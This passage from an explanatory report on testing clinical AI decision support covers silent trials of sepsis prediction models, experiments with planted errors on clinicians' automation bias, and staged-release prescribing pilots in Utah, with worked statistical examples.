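| Tuttle and colleagues, silent | Second, standard | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

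The studies used different definitions of sepsis, so the table alone can't prove that the model improved. Wong and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did better at every site. The second version also relies less on clinicians' suspicion, because its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only predictions made before any order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

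Dutta and colleagues likewise concluded that the model still performed well before treatment began. With the Sepsis-3 definition, performance did not drop when they ended the evaluation at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they ended it at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which tends to be higher where sepsis is more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction probably changed the mix of patients too. I would treat the model's performance before treatment as an open question for hospitals where doctors order lactate early.

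The definition of sepsis also changed the results. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of visits to Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3 and in 1.2% under the definition US regulators use to judge hospitals' sepsis care. With the regulators' definition, the AUROC rose to 0.94 but the positive predictive value fell to 7%. A hospital should therefore choose the definition before the trial starts.

As in the Berlin study, the results depended on the scoring method. Tuttle and colleagues repeated their analysis hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Dutta and colleagues' hourly AUROC over the same horizon was much higher, at 0.84. Local training may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay,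 so the model's score could not benefit from the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts muted later, correct ones in patients who went on to develop sepsis. A silent trial should therefore test the alerts as staff would receive them, including any muting.

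### How long to run, and in which patients

The length of a trial depends on the number of patients who develop the condition, not on the number of weeks. To estimate a sensitivity $Se$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, the trial needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,Se(1-Se)}{d^2}$$

patients with the condition. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 246. If 10% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 2,500 patients, but if 2% have it, it needs about 12,300. The calendar still matters, though. The Mass General Brigham trial ran from March to August. Its accuracy was stable from week to week, but that says little about a winter with many flu patients.

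Each important subgroup needs enough cases to be assessed separately. At Tufts, the model had a higher AUROC for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), but at the shared threshold it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. Young patients rarely reached a high score, and fewer than 1% of those without sepsis set off an alert, so a lower threshold for them might catch more cases without adding many false alerts. However, the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%.

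Performance also varies by hospital unit. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal measurements. A hospital that plans to use the alarm only in intensive care should ignore the overall figure.

### The cost to small hospitals

Small hospitals may never collect enough cases. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If the cases were evenly split, each hospital would need more than two years to reach 246 cases, and the software would probably have changed by then. Kwong and colleagues add that a silent trial needs people with AI expertise, somewhere to store the data, and a clinician who can secure funding.

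But a small hospital can still detect a gross technical failure, like the image format problem, with a few dozen patients, even though that is too few to establish the model's sensitivity. The Toronto model had originally cleared 69% of healthy kidneys. If it had still been working that well, the chance of its flagging ten healthy kidneys in a row would have been $0.31^{10}$, less than 1 in 100,000.

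To check a model's accuracy, small hospitals could pool their cases or rely on results from similar hospitals. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Results from a large teaching hospital may therefore overstate or understate how well a model would perform at a rural one. Some models do perform well at other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch at four community sites and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

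Some larger hospitals also lack local testing. Wong and colleagues, citing national research on US hospitals, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using Epic's first model. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic now says that local validation is consistent with its guidance. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should do the work and pay for it.

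### Reviewing the errors and deciding

A clinician should read the charts of a sample of missed cases and false alarms. A miss may come from a late laboratory result, a patient outside the intended use, or a wrong label. A false alarm may turn out to be a different emergency, or a deterioration that clinicians noticed and prevented without the software.

The last kind is hard to recognize afterwards, so Tonekaboni and colleagues designed a trial in which clinicians judge the risk at the bedside. It was planned for six months in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit, with up to 1,200 patients. The reviewers are medical trainees who work in the unit but aren't responsible for patients while they take part. A trainee scans a code at the bed, enters an estimate of the patient's risk, and only then sees the model's estimate. The trainee can correct it and write down why. This shows where the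 model's estimates differ from clinicians' and whether seeing the model's estimate changes their minds. The paper doesn't report results.

While the output is hidden, a hospital can check the software's accuracy, how long it takes to use, and what families think of using AI. Kwong and colleagues timed their software, which took less than a minute to use, and surveyed 44 families. About two thirds supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor, a concern the hospital could address before the software is first used in care.

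The hospital should write down in advance which results would lead it to switch the system on, repair it or drop it. At the most balanced threshold at Mass General Brigham, 21% of all visits would have triggered an alert, staff would have assessed about nine patients for each case of sepsis, and the median warning time was 3.4 hours. Those results might justify having a nurse take a second look at flagged patients, but not giving all of them antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues found that the model offered a net benefit only where false alarms do little harm.

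### What a hidden treatment recommendation can show

A silent trial can't show whether a treatment policy's advice would have helped, and the problem grows with each successive decision. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor at ten o'clock, but the doctor gives fluid and the patient's blood pressure recovers. The policy's two o'clock recommendation is then based on a condition that resulted from the doctor's choice. It may be sensible for that patient, but the patient might have been in a different state if the doctor had followed the earlier advice. Each stored recommendation is therefore only the first step in a course of treatment that no patient receives in full.

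During a silent run, the hospital can count, for example, how often the policy would leave very low blood pressure untreated in current patients, or how often it fails to produce a recommendation on time. Clinicians can review cases where the policy and the treating doctor strongly disagree. Comparing deaths between patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy and those whose doctors didn't would repeat the mistake behind the AI Clinician's U-shaped graph.

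This problem is milder for language models. A hospital can silently run its clinicians' real questions through a model and grade the answers, but it can't see which follow-up questions the clinicians would have asked.

### When a hidden output shows a patient in danger

During a silent trial, someone on the research team may notice a high score for a patient who is still on the ward. If they say nothing, that patient could miss treatment. Even a poor model will sometimes raise a correct alarm when clinicians are late, as happened with the 183 patients in Michigan.

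Passing on every high score is a poor solution because it would put an untested system into use without the training and staffing that a real launch requires. At Mass General Brigham, about eight of every nine such messages would have been false alarms. Passing on the scores would also undermine the ethical basis of the trial. In Tonekaboni and colleagues' study, the ethics board waived patients' consent partly because the trial wouldn't alter care.

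Under a workable rule, reviewers don't tell the treating team about a high score alone. But if they see something in the chart that any clinician would report, such as a dangerously low blood pressure that nobody has treated, they tell the team at once, whatever the model's output. They record the intervention so that the analysis can account for it. Where the design allows, researchers can avoid most of these situations by opening the stored scores only after patients have gone home. The trial still withholds the alarm from any patient it would have helped, so the ethics board should agree to the rule before the trial begins, and the trial should run no longer than necessary.

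## Testing whether clinicians catch the system's mistakes

A silent trial hides the system's output from clinicians, so it can't show how they would respond to it. The case for using decision support often rests on the assumption that clinicians who can overrule a recommendation will do so when it is wrong. Legal duties of human oversight depend on the same assumption. A hospital can test this assumption with simulated patients before real ones are at risk.

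Clinicians can miss the system's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also includes failures to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a nurse might not examine a feverish patient because the sepsis alarm hasn't gone off.

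Clinicians also dismiss good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the software's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They rejected the software's diagnosis 104 times, and their own final answer was right in only 33 of those cases. In the randomized study by Wu and colleagues, physicians' plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's plans, if the physicians had included every recommendation the model showed them.

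### Which totals matter

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Clinicians reject 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones.

| | Right recommendations (950) | Wrong recommendations (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians follow | 855 | 20 |
| Clinicians reject | 95 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions by clinicians without the system, same cases | 133 | 10 |

The overall agreement rate of 87.5% is easy to measure but nearly useless, because it combines 855 good decisions with 20 potentially dangerous ones. The rates at which clinicians caught wrong recommendations (60%) and rejected right ones (10%) are more informative.

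Suppose that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision. The clinicians then make 115 wrong decisions (the 20 errors they missed plus the 95 they introduced), compared with 50 if they had followed every recommendation. Their oversight could still be worthwhile if the 30 errors they caught were deadly and the 95 they introduced were trivial, so testers need to count errors by severity. The second assumption may not hold in sepsis, where a doctor who rejects a good dose may choose another good one.

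To tell whether the system helps, we need to compare these results with those of unaided clinicians. In the last row of the table, unaided clinicians make 143 wrong decisions, 28 more than clinicians using the system. But in the 50 cases where the system's advice is wrong, clinicians using it make 20 wrong decisions instead of 10. If unaided clinicians had made only 100 wrong decisions in total, the same system would have made care worse.

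Following a wrong recommendation isn't always automation bias, because the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. In the example, that could explain up to 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations that clinicians followed.

### A test with planted errors

If the software is good, testers may wait a long time for it to make enough mistakes to show whether clinicians catch them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial with pathologists, the software was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The study counted 12 readings as harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the software was wrong.

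Testers can speed this up by planting errors. They write realistic cases, attach recommendations they know to be wrong to some of them, and mix these with correct ones. For a system that doses fluids and vasopressors, each doctor might see 12 cases with three planted errors:

- **Mild:** slightly more fluid than a recovering patient needs.
- **Moderate:** a large volume of fluid for a patient who already has fluid in the lungs.
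- **Severe:** neither drug for a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg and rising lactate.

Before the test, intensive care doctors who won't take part in it should agree that each planted recommendation is wrong. Because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis, they will agree most easily on extreme errors, so the test will reveal less about subtle ones. If 40 doctors each see one severe error and all of them reject it, a miss rate as high as 7.5% is still plausible under the $3/n$ rule.

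Participants should have only as much time as on a ward round, with interruptions such as a phone call or another patient's alarm. A randomly chosen control group should treat the same cases without the system. Some experiments instead ask each doctor for a dose before and after showing the recommendation. This design needs fewer doctors, but committing to a dose first may protect them from bad advice, so the result may not apply to a ward where the recommendation appears immediately.

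Testers should record what doctors finally order, because doctors' stated trust in a recommendation doesn't reliably show whether they will follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

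A test with many planted errors will also make the system look worse overall than it would be in use. To correct for this, testers can measure the effects of right and wrong advice separately and combine them:

$$\text{wrong decisions prevented per case}=(1-e)\,b-e\,h$$

Here $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong in real use, $b$ is the fall in wrong decisions when the recommendation is right, and $h$ is the rise when it is wrong. In the invented example, $b$ is 4 percentage points (from 14% to 10%) and $h$ is 20 points (from 20% to 40%). With 5% of recommendations wrong, the system prevents a net 2.8 wrong decisions per 100 cases. In a test where half the recommendations were wrong, it would cause a net 8 per 100. The system causes more wrong decisions than it prevents once more than about 17% of its recommendations are wrong.

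The correction assumes that doctors are equally alert in both settings. They may be less alert on a real ward, where they might go weeks without seeing an error.

### How sepsis doctors responded

In the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, each of the 86 doctors saw 16 written cases. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with the AI Clinician's doses, and some with those doses and the measurements that had most influenced them. The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour. Other doctors' doses shifted fluid prescriptions by 70, which was not significant.

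Nagendran's team found that neither doctors' attitudes to AI nor their years of experience clearly predicted how closely they followed its advice. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the team could measure the AI's influence but not whether it was good or bad. However, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that attitudes did influence acceptance in 10 of 11 studies.

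The 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues gives a better idea of what doctors do with a recommendation they doubt. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician and picked four patients for whom its advice differed from usual treatment. The 24 intensive care clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they could see its advice and 33% of the time when they couldn't, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

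The clinicians thought aloud, so the researchers could follow their reasoning. Seven ignored the AI throughout, two always accepted some part of its advice, and three either accepted or rejected it whole. The other twelve negotiated. One was about to start a vasopressor as recommended, noticed that the patient hadn't received any fluid, and decided to give some as well. Testers need to record the actual doses to capture a decision like this. Eleven clinicians also said they would have wanted to gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. Written cases don't allow these checks, which might have exposed a bad recommendation.

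Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, created a setting closer to a real ward by putting 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis and gave doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust, but two of the six were deliberately unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

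The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes cases where a doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, if one was available. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then argued for the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let it go ahead.

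This is the most encouraging result for human oversight in sepsis, but the conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, had already committed to a dose, and knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. The errors were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge could inflate the share that doctors stopped. Even so, the doctors would have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

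Rejected advice can also influence the dose. The researchers measured influence as

$$\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it fully. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kg per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.90, rejects it as absurd and orders 0.18. The influence is only 0.1, but the dose has nearly doubled. In the experiment, influence didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, presumably because the unsafe recommendations were much further from what doctors had planned. Testers should therefore compare final doses with the control group's, even when every doctor says no to the planted error.

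### How doctors responded to wrong diagnoses

Clinicians have done worse in experiments on diagnosis. The 2026 review found that wrong advice lowered their performance in nine of ten studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

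An extreme vasopressor dose is easier to recognize as wrong than a slightly incorrect mammogram rating, which may explain much of the difference from the sepsis simulation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that automation bias grows as advice becomes harder to check. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will catch mistakes at the same rate in different tasks.

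Practice with a system may not solve the problem either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The physicians struggled to learn that both groups responded equally, even though they saw the result of each treatment, which was enough to show it.

Planted errors in language-model advice have also misled doctors with AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group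 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

Both groups had the model's advice, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. It can't show whether the physicians given wrong advice would have done better with none. If the scores average all six cases, the gap between the groups on the three altered cases was probably larger than 14 points.

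### The dispute over explanations

One proposed remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. Supporters argue that nobody can oversee a system without knowing the reasons for its advice. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model trained on intensive care records that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. A doctor who saw this reason would know the prediction could fail if the pattern of visits changed. Clinicians also say they want explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care staff, in which 79% said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust.

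Critics worry that explanations can do harm by increasing trust in wrong advice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, and some clinicians also saw image explanations. For a biased model, these could highlight something plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density.

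| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, a change that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. It does show that clinicians can see evidence of a model's mistake and still follow its advice.

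Eye tracking in the sepsis simulation suggests one reason. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors didn't look more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice either, so there was no sign that they were trying to find out what had gone wrong.

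The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 radiologists to one of four groups: no help, GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers concluded that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify errors.

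Their other results don't support that conclusion well. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the standard output, and 80% with the ranked list. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% versus 75% of cases). Among cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect. The radiologists may have gained mainly from better advice, or from accepting good advice more readily.

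Citations to real papers can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer already appealed to them.

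Explanations can improve average decisions, but these experiments give little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice at the bedside. Explanations are more useful to reviewers who examine a policy in advance, with enough time to follow up an odd reason. A hospital that relies on explanations as a safeguard should include them in its planted-error test. It can also plant bad explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the reasons behind insulin doses without telling the doctors. If doctors are equally confident with shuffled reasons, they aren't using the reasons to check the dose.

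### Designs that make errors easier to catch

Some direct evidence supports showing clinicians how uncertain the system's recommendations are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and numeric rating based on assessments by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

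The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. If several models make the same natural mistake, the traffic light could be green when the doctor most needs a warning. Before adopting such a signal, a hospital should check how often it is green on the system's real errors.

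There is less evidence that asking for the clinician's view first, as suggested earlier for dosing, prevents automation bias. Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up 23 correct answers. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a non-clinical experiment, showing people the advice only after they had decided didn't significantly change how often they agreed with wrong advice, though there were few such cases. Asking first is probably worth the extra time only when a wrong dose could cause serious harm.

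None of these experiments tested whether giving doctors protected time to check a recommendation helps them catch errors. Doctors in the sepsis simulation had a high catch rate and could take as long as they liked, which supports protecting time but doesn't prove that it works. Extra time may help little if doctors use it to reread the recommendation. It seems better to link the time to a specific check, such as examining the patient's lungs and fluid balance before giving a large volume. A hospital can test whether protected time helps by running the planted-error test under normal ward pressure and again with protected time.

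Doctors also need a colleague they can ask for a second opinion. In the simulation, junior doctors asked for one in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if senior advice is available. If the hospital has no senior doctor on the unit at night, it should test junior doctors without senior advice and use the result to decide whether they can have the system on night shifts.

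## First use with patients under staged release and stopping rules

Doctors in a simulation know that no patient will die if they are wrong, and the experiment ends within hours. A hospital needs real patients to learn whether staff open recommendations at night, whether earlier alarms lead to earlier antibiotics, and whether nurses stop screening by hand once they get used to the software. Live use can also change the data the system uses. If alarms lead doctors to order more lactate tests, a predictor that treats such an order as a sign of illness will give more patients high scores.

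A few dozen patients can answer most of these questions. Finding out whether patients do better can take thousands.

### Limiting exposure

A staged release limits how many patients a fault can affect before someone notices it. For a system like the AI Clinician, the first stage might involve three senior intensive care doctors on weekday shifts. They would use it only for patients already on continuous blood pressure monitoring, so that staff would quickly notice the effects of a bad dose. A doctor would have to approve every dose change. The hospital could then add junior doctors, night shifts and sicker patients in separate stages, because if it added all three at once and errors rose, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

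The first users often know the system best, so their results may not hold for others. In the sepsis simulation by Festor and colleagues, the nurse talked two doctors into accepting an unsafe recommendation, and both were junior.

### The Utah acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne treatment. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the software produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The pilot reduces physicians' involvement in three stages.

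| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the software has prescribed, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

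To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the software must not have missed a "hard stop", a case it should have blocked or passed to a person, such as pregnancy or severe acne. The software can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to physician approval of every prescription.

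From stage 2 onwards, the software prescribes and the patient receives the drug without a clinician deciding first, so it is no longer decision support. The state had to relax its rules for 12 months to allow this. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the exemption is not an endorsement, and Nolla can't disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. A hospital that only wants advice for its doctors would stay in stage 1, but Nolla's schedule raises questions that apply to any staged release.

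### What the first hundred patients can show

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the $3/n$ rule would still leave an error rate of 3% plausible. At that rate, the next 400 patients would receive 12 wrong prescriptions, and each could go unnoticed for up to a week.

The pilot can also advance when physicians disagree with some prescriptions. If they agree with 95 of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. Software with a true rate of 90% would reach at least 95 of 100 about 6% of the time.

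Requiring no serious adverse events in stage 1 is a weaker test of the software than it looks, because the two doctors can block a dangerous prescription before anyone uses it. A clean record therefore reflects both the software and the doctors' checks, which end in stage 2. Four weeks is also too short to judge whether the treatment works, since acne creams usually take two or three months to have their full effect.

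Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. That many cases could give a precise estimate of agreement, but not of how patients use a phone in poor light at home or what they do when a cream stings.

A physician who sees the software's choice first may go along with it, so agreement doesn't show that the choice is right. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should publish how often reviewers disagree with the software and how often they disagree with one another. If two physicians working separately choose the same treatment in only 90% of cases, 95% agreement with the software may mean that the reviewers are deferring to it.

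In an earlier Utah pilot, the rate at which physicians agreed with the software depended on how the company counted agreement. The software, from Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* adds that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review.

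With a pass mark of 95%, the software would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. If the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, that review could not have lowered the rate. The company and the regulator therefore need to agree on which figure counts before they see either. The physicians also considered only 69% of the refill software's referrals to doctors appropriate. Unnecessary referrals are the safer kind of error, but they take up doctors' time.

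The Doctronic pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications and has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that, in an April 2026 letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

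### When later review is too late

Nolla's 10% sample in stage 3 will find a common fault quickly but could miss a rare one for months. If the software issues $k$ bad prescriptions in a month, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about

$$1-0.9^k$$

This is 41% for five bad prescriptions and 90% for 22. Reviewing every reported side effect helps only if patients notice the problem and report it.

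Such gaps may be tolerable for an acne cream, which usually causes irritated skin at worst and which the patient can stop using. A vasopressor overdose can injure someone within minutes, so a review the following week protects only later patients. For sepsis dosing, a hospital should keep requiring a doctor's approval before every dose change, however well the early stages go. It can use later review to check the approvals, for example by looking for doctors who approve every change.

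### Reporting an early live study

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first small studies of AI decision support in live care. These studies come after silent trials and before large comparative ones, so they mainly examine safety, errors and how people use the software. An international group of researchers published the guideline in 2022, with 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

Authors following the guideline describe the intended use, the software version, the patients, and the users and their training. They report how often users followed the recommendations, what errors and malfunctions occurred, what harm resulted, and whether users' behaviour changed with practice. They also report any changes to the system during the study. If developers raise an alarm threshold in week three, the false-alarm counts from the first two weeks don't apply to the version the hospital will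 keep.

DECIDE-AI sets no thresholds that a system must meet, so a study can follow it fully and still describe a dangerous system. Its reporting lets another hospital tell whether the results apply to its own staff and patients. CONSORT-AI, a separate guideline, covers randomized trials.

### Why prompt and late responders aren't comparable

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that about 2,000 staff at five sites used it over two years in more than 760,000 patient encounters, including over 17,000 with sepsis. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts instead of dismissing them automatically, which is good evidence that they found the alarm usable.

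The evidence on deaths is weaker. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert waited longer. After adjusting for differences in the patients' records, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of about 18%. But they did not assign patients to a prompt or late response, and clinicians probably respond faster when sepsis is obvious.

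In this invented example, the speed of the response has no effect on anyone's survival:

| Patients with an alert | Number | Mortality | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 600 | 10% | 480 | 120 |
| Puzzling illness | 400 | 20% | 160 | 240 |

Of the 640 patients with a prompt response, 80 die (12.5%), compared with 60 of the 360 with a late one (16.7%). Mortality therefore looks 25% lower after a prompt response, although responding promptly saved nobody. The TREWS team's adjustment can remove such a difference only if the records show what made some patients puzzling. A busy ward could produce the same pattern, because it delays both responses to alerts and the rest of patients' care.

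The comparison also leaves out patients treated without TREWS, so even with perfect adjustment it would show only the benefit of answering an alert quickly. To measure the benefit of installing TREWS, a hospital group could introduce it on its wards in random order and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting.

### When a randomized trial is needed

A randomized trial is necessary when the claim is that patients will do better and the expected gain is smaller than the ordinary differences between patients, doctors or years. Most decision support meets both conditions. A randomized trial is hardly needed to reject a system that has already failed its silent trial.

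To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a bad outcome from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. If a policy really halved sepsis mortality from 16% to 8%, as the more cautious reading of the AI Clinician's estimate implies, about 250 patients in each group would be enough. A fall from 16% to 15% is easier to believe and would still save many lives, but detecting it would take about 20,500 in each group.

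### The language-model trial in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced some of the best evidence on language models in live use. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first tried reminders based on decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of daily cases, and then an early language-model assistant. Penda redesigned that assistant as AI Consult, which checks the clinician's notes during the visit and is designed to step in at key decisions without overwhelming staff with alerts.

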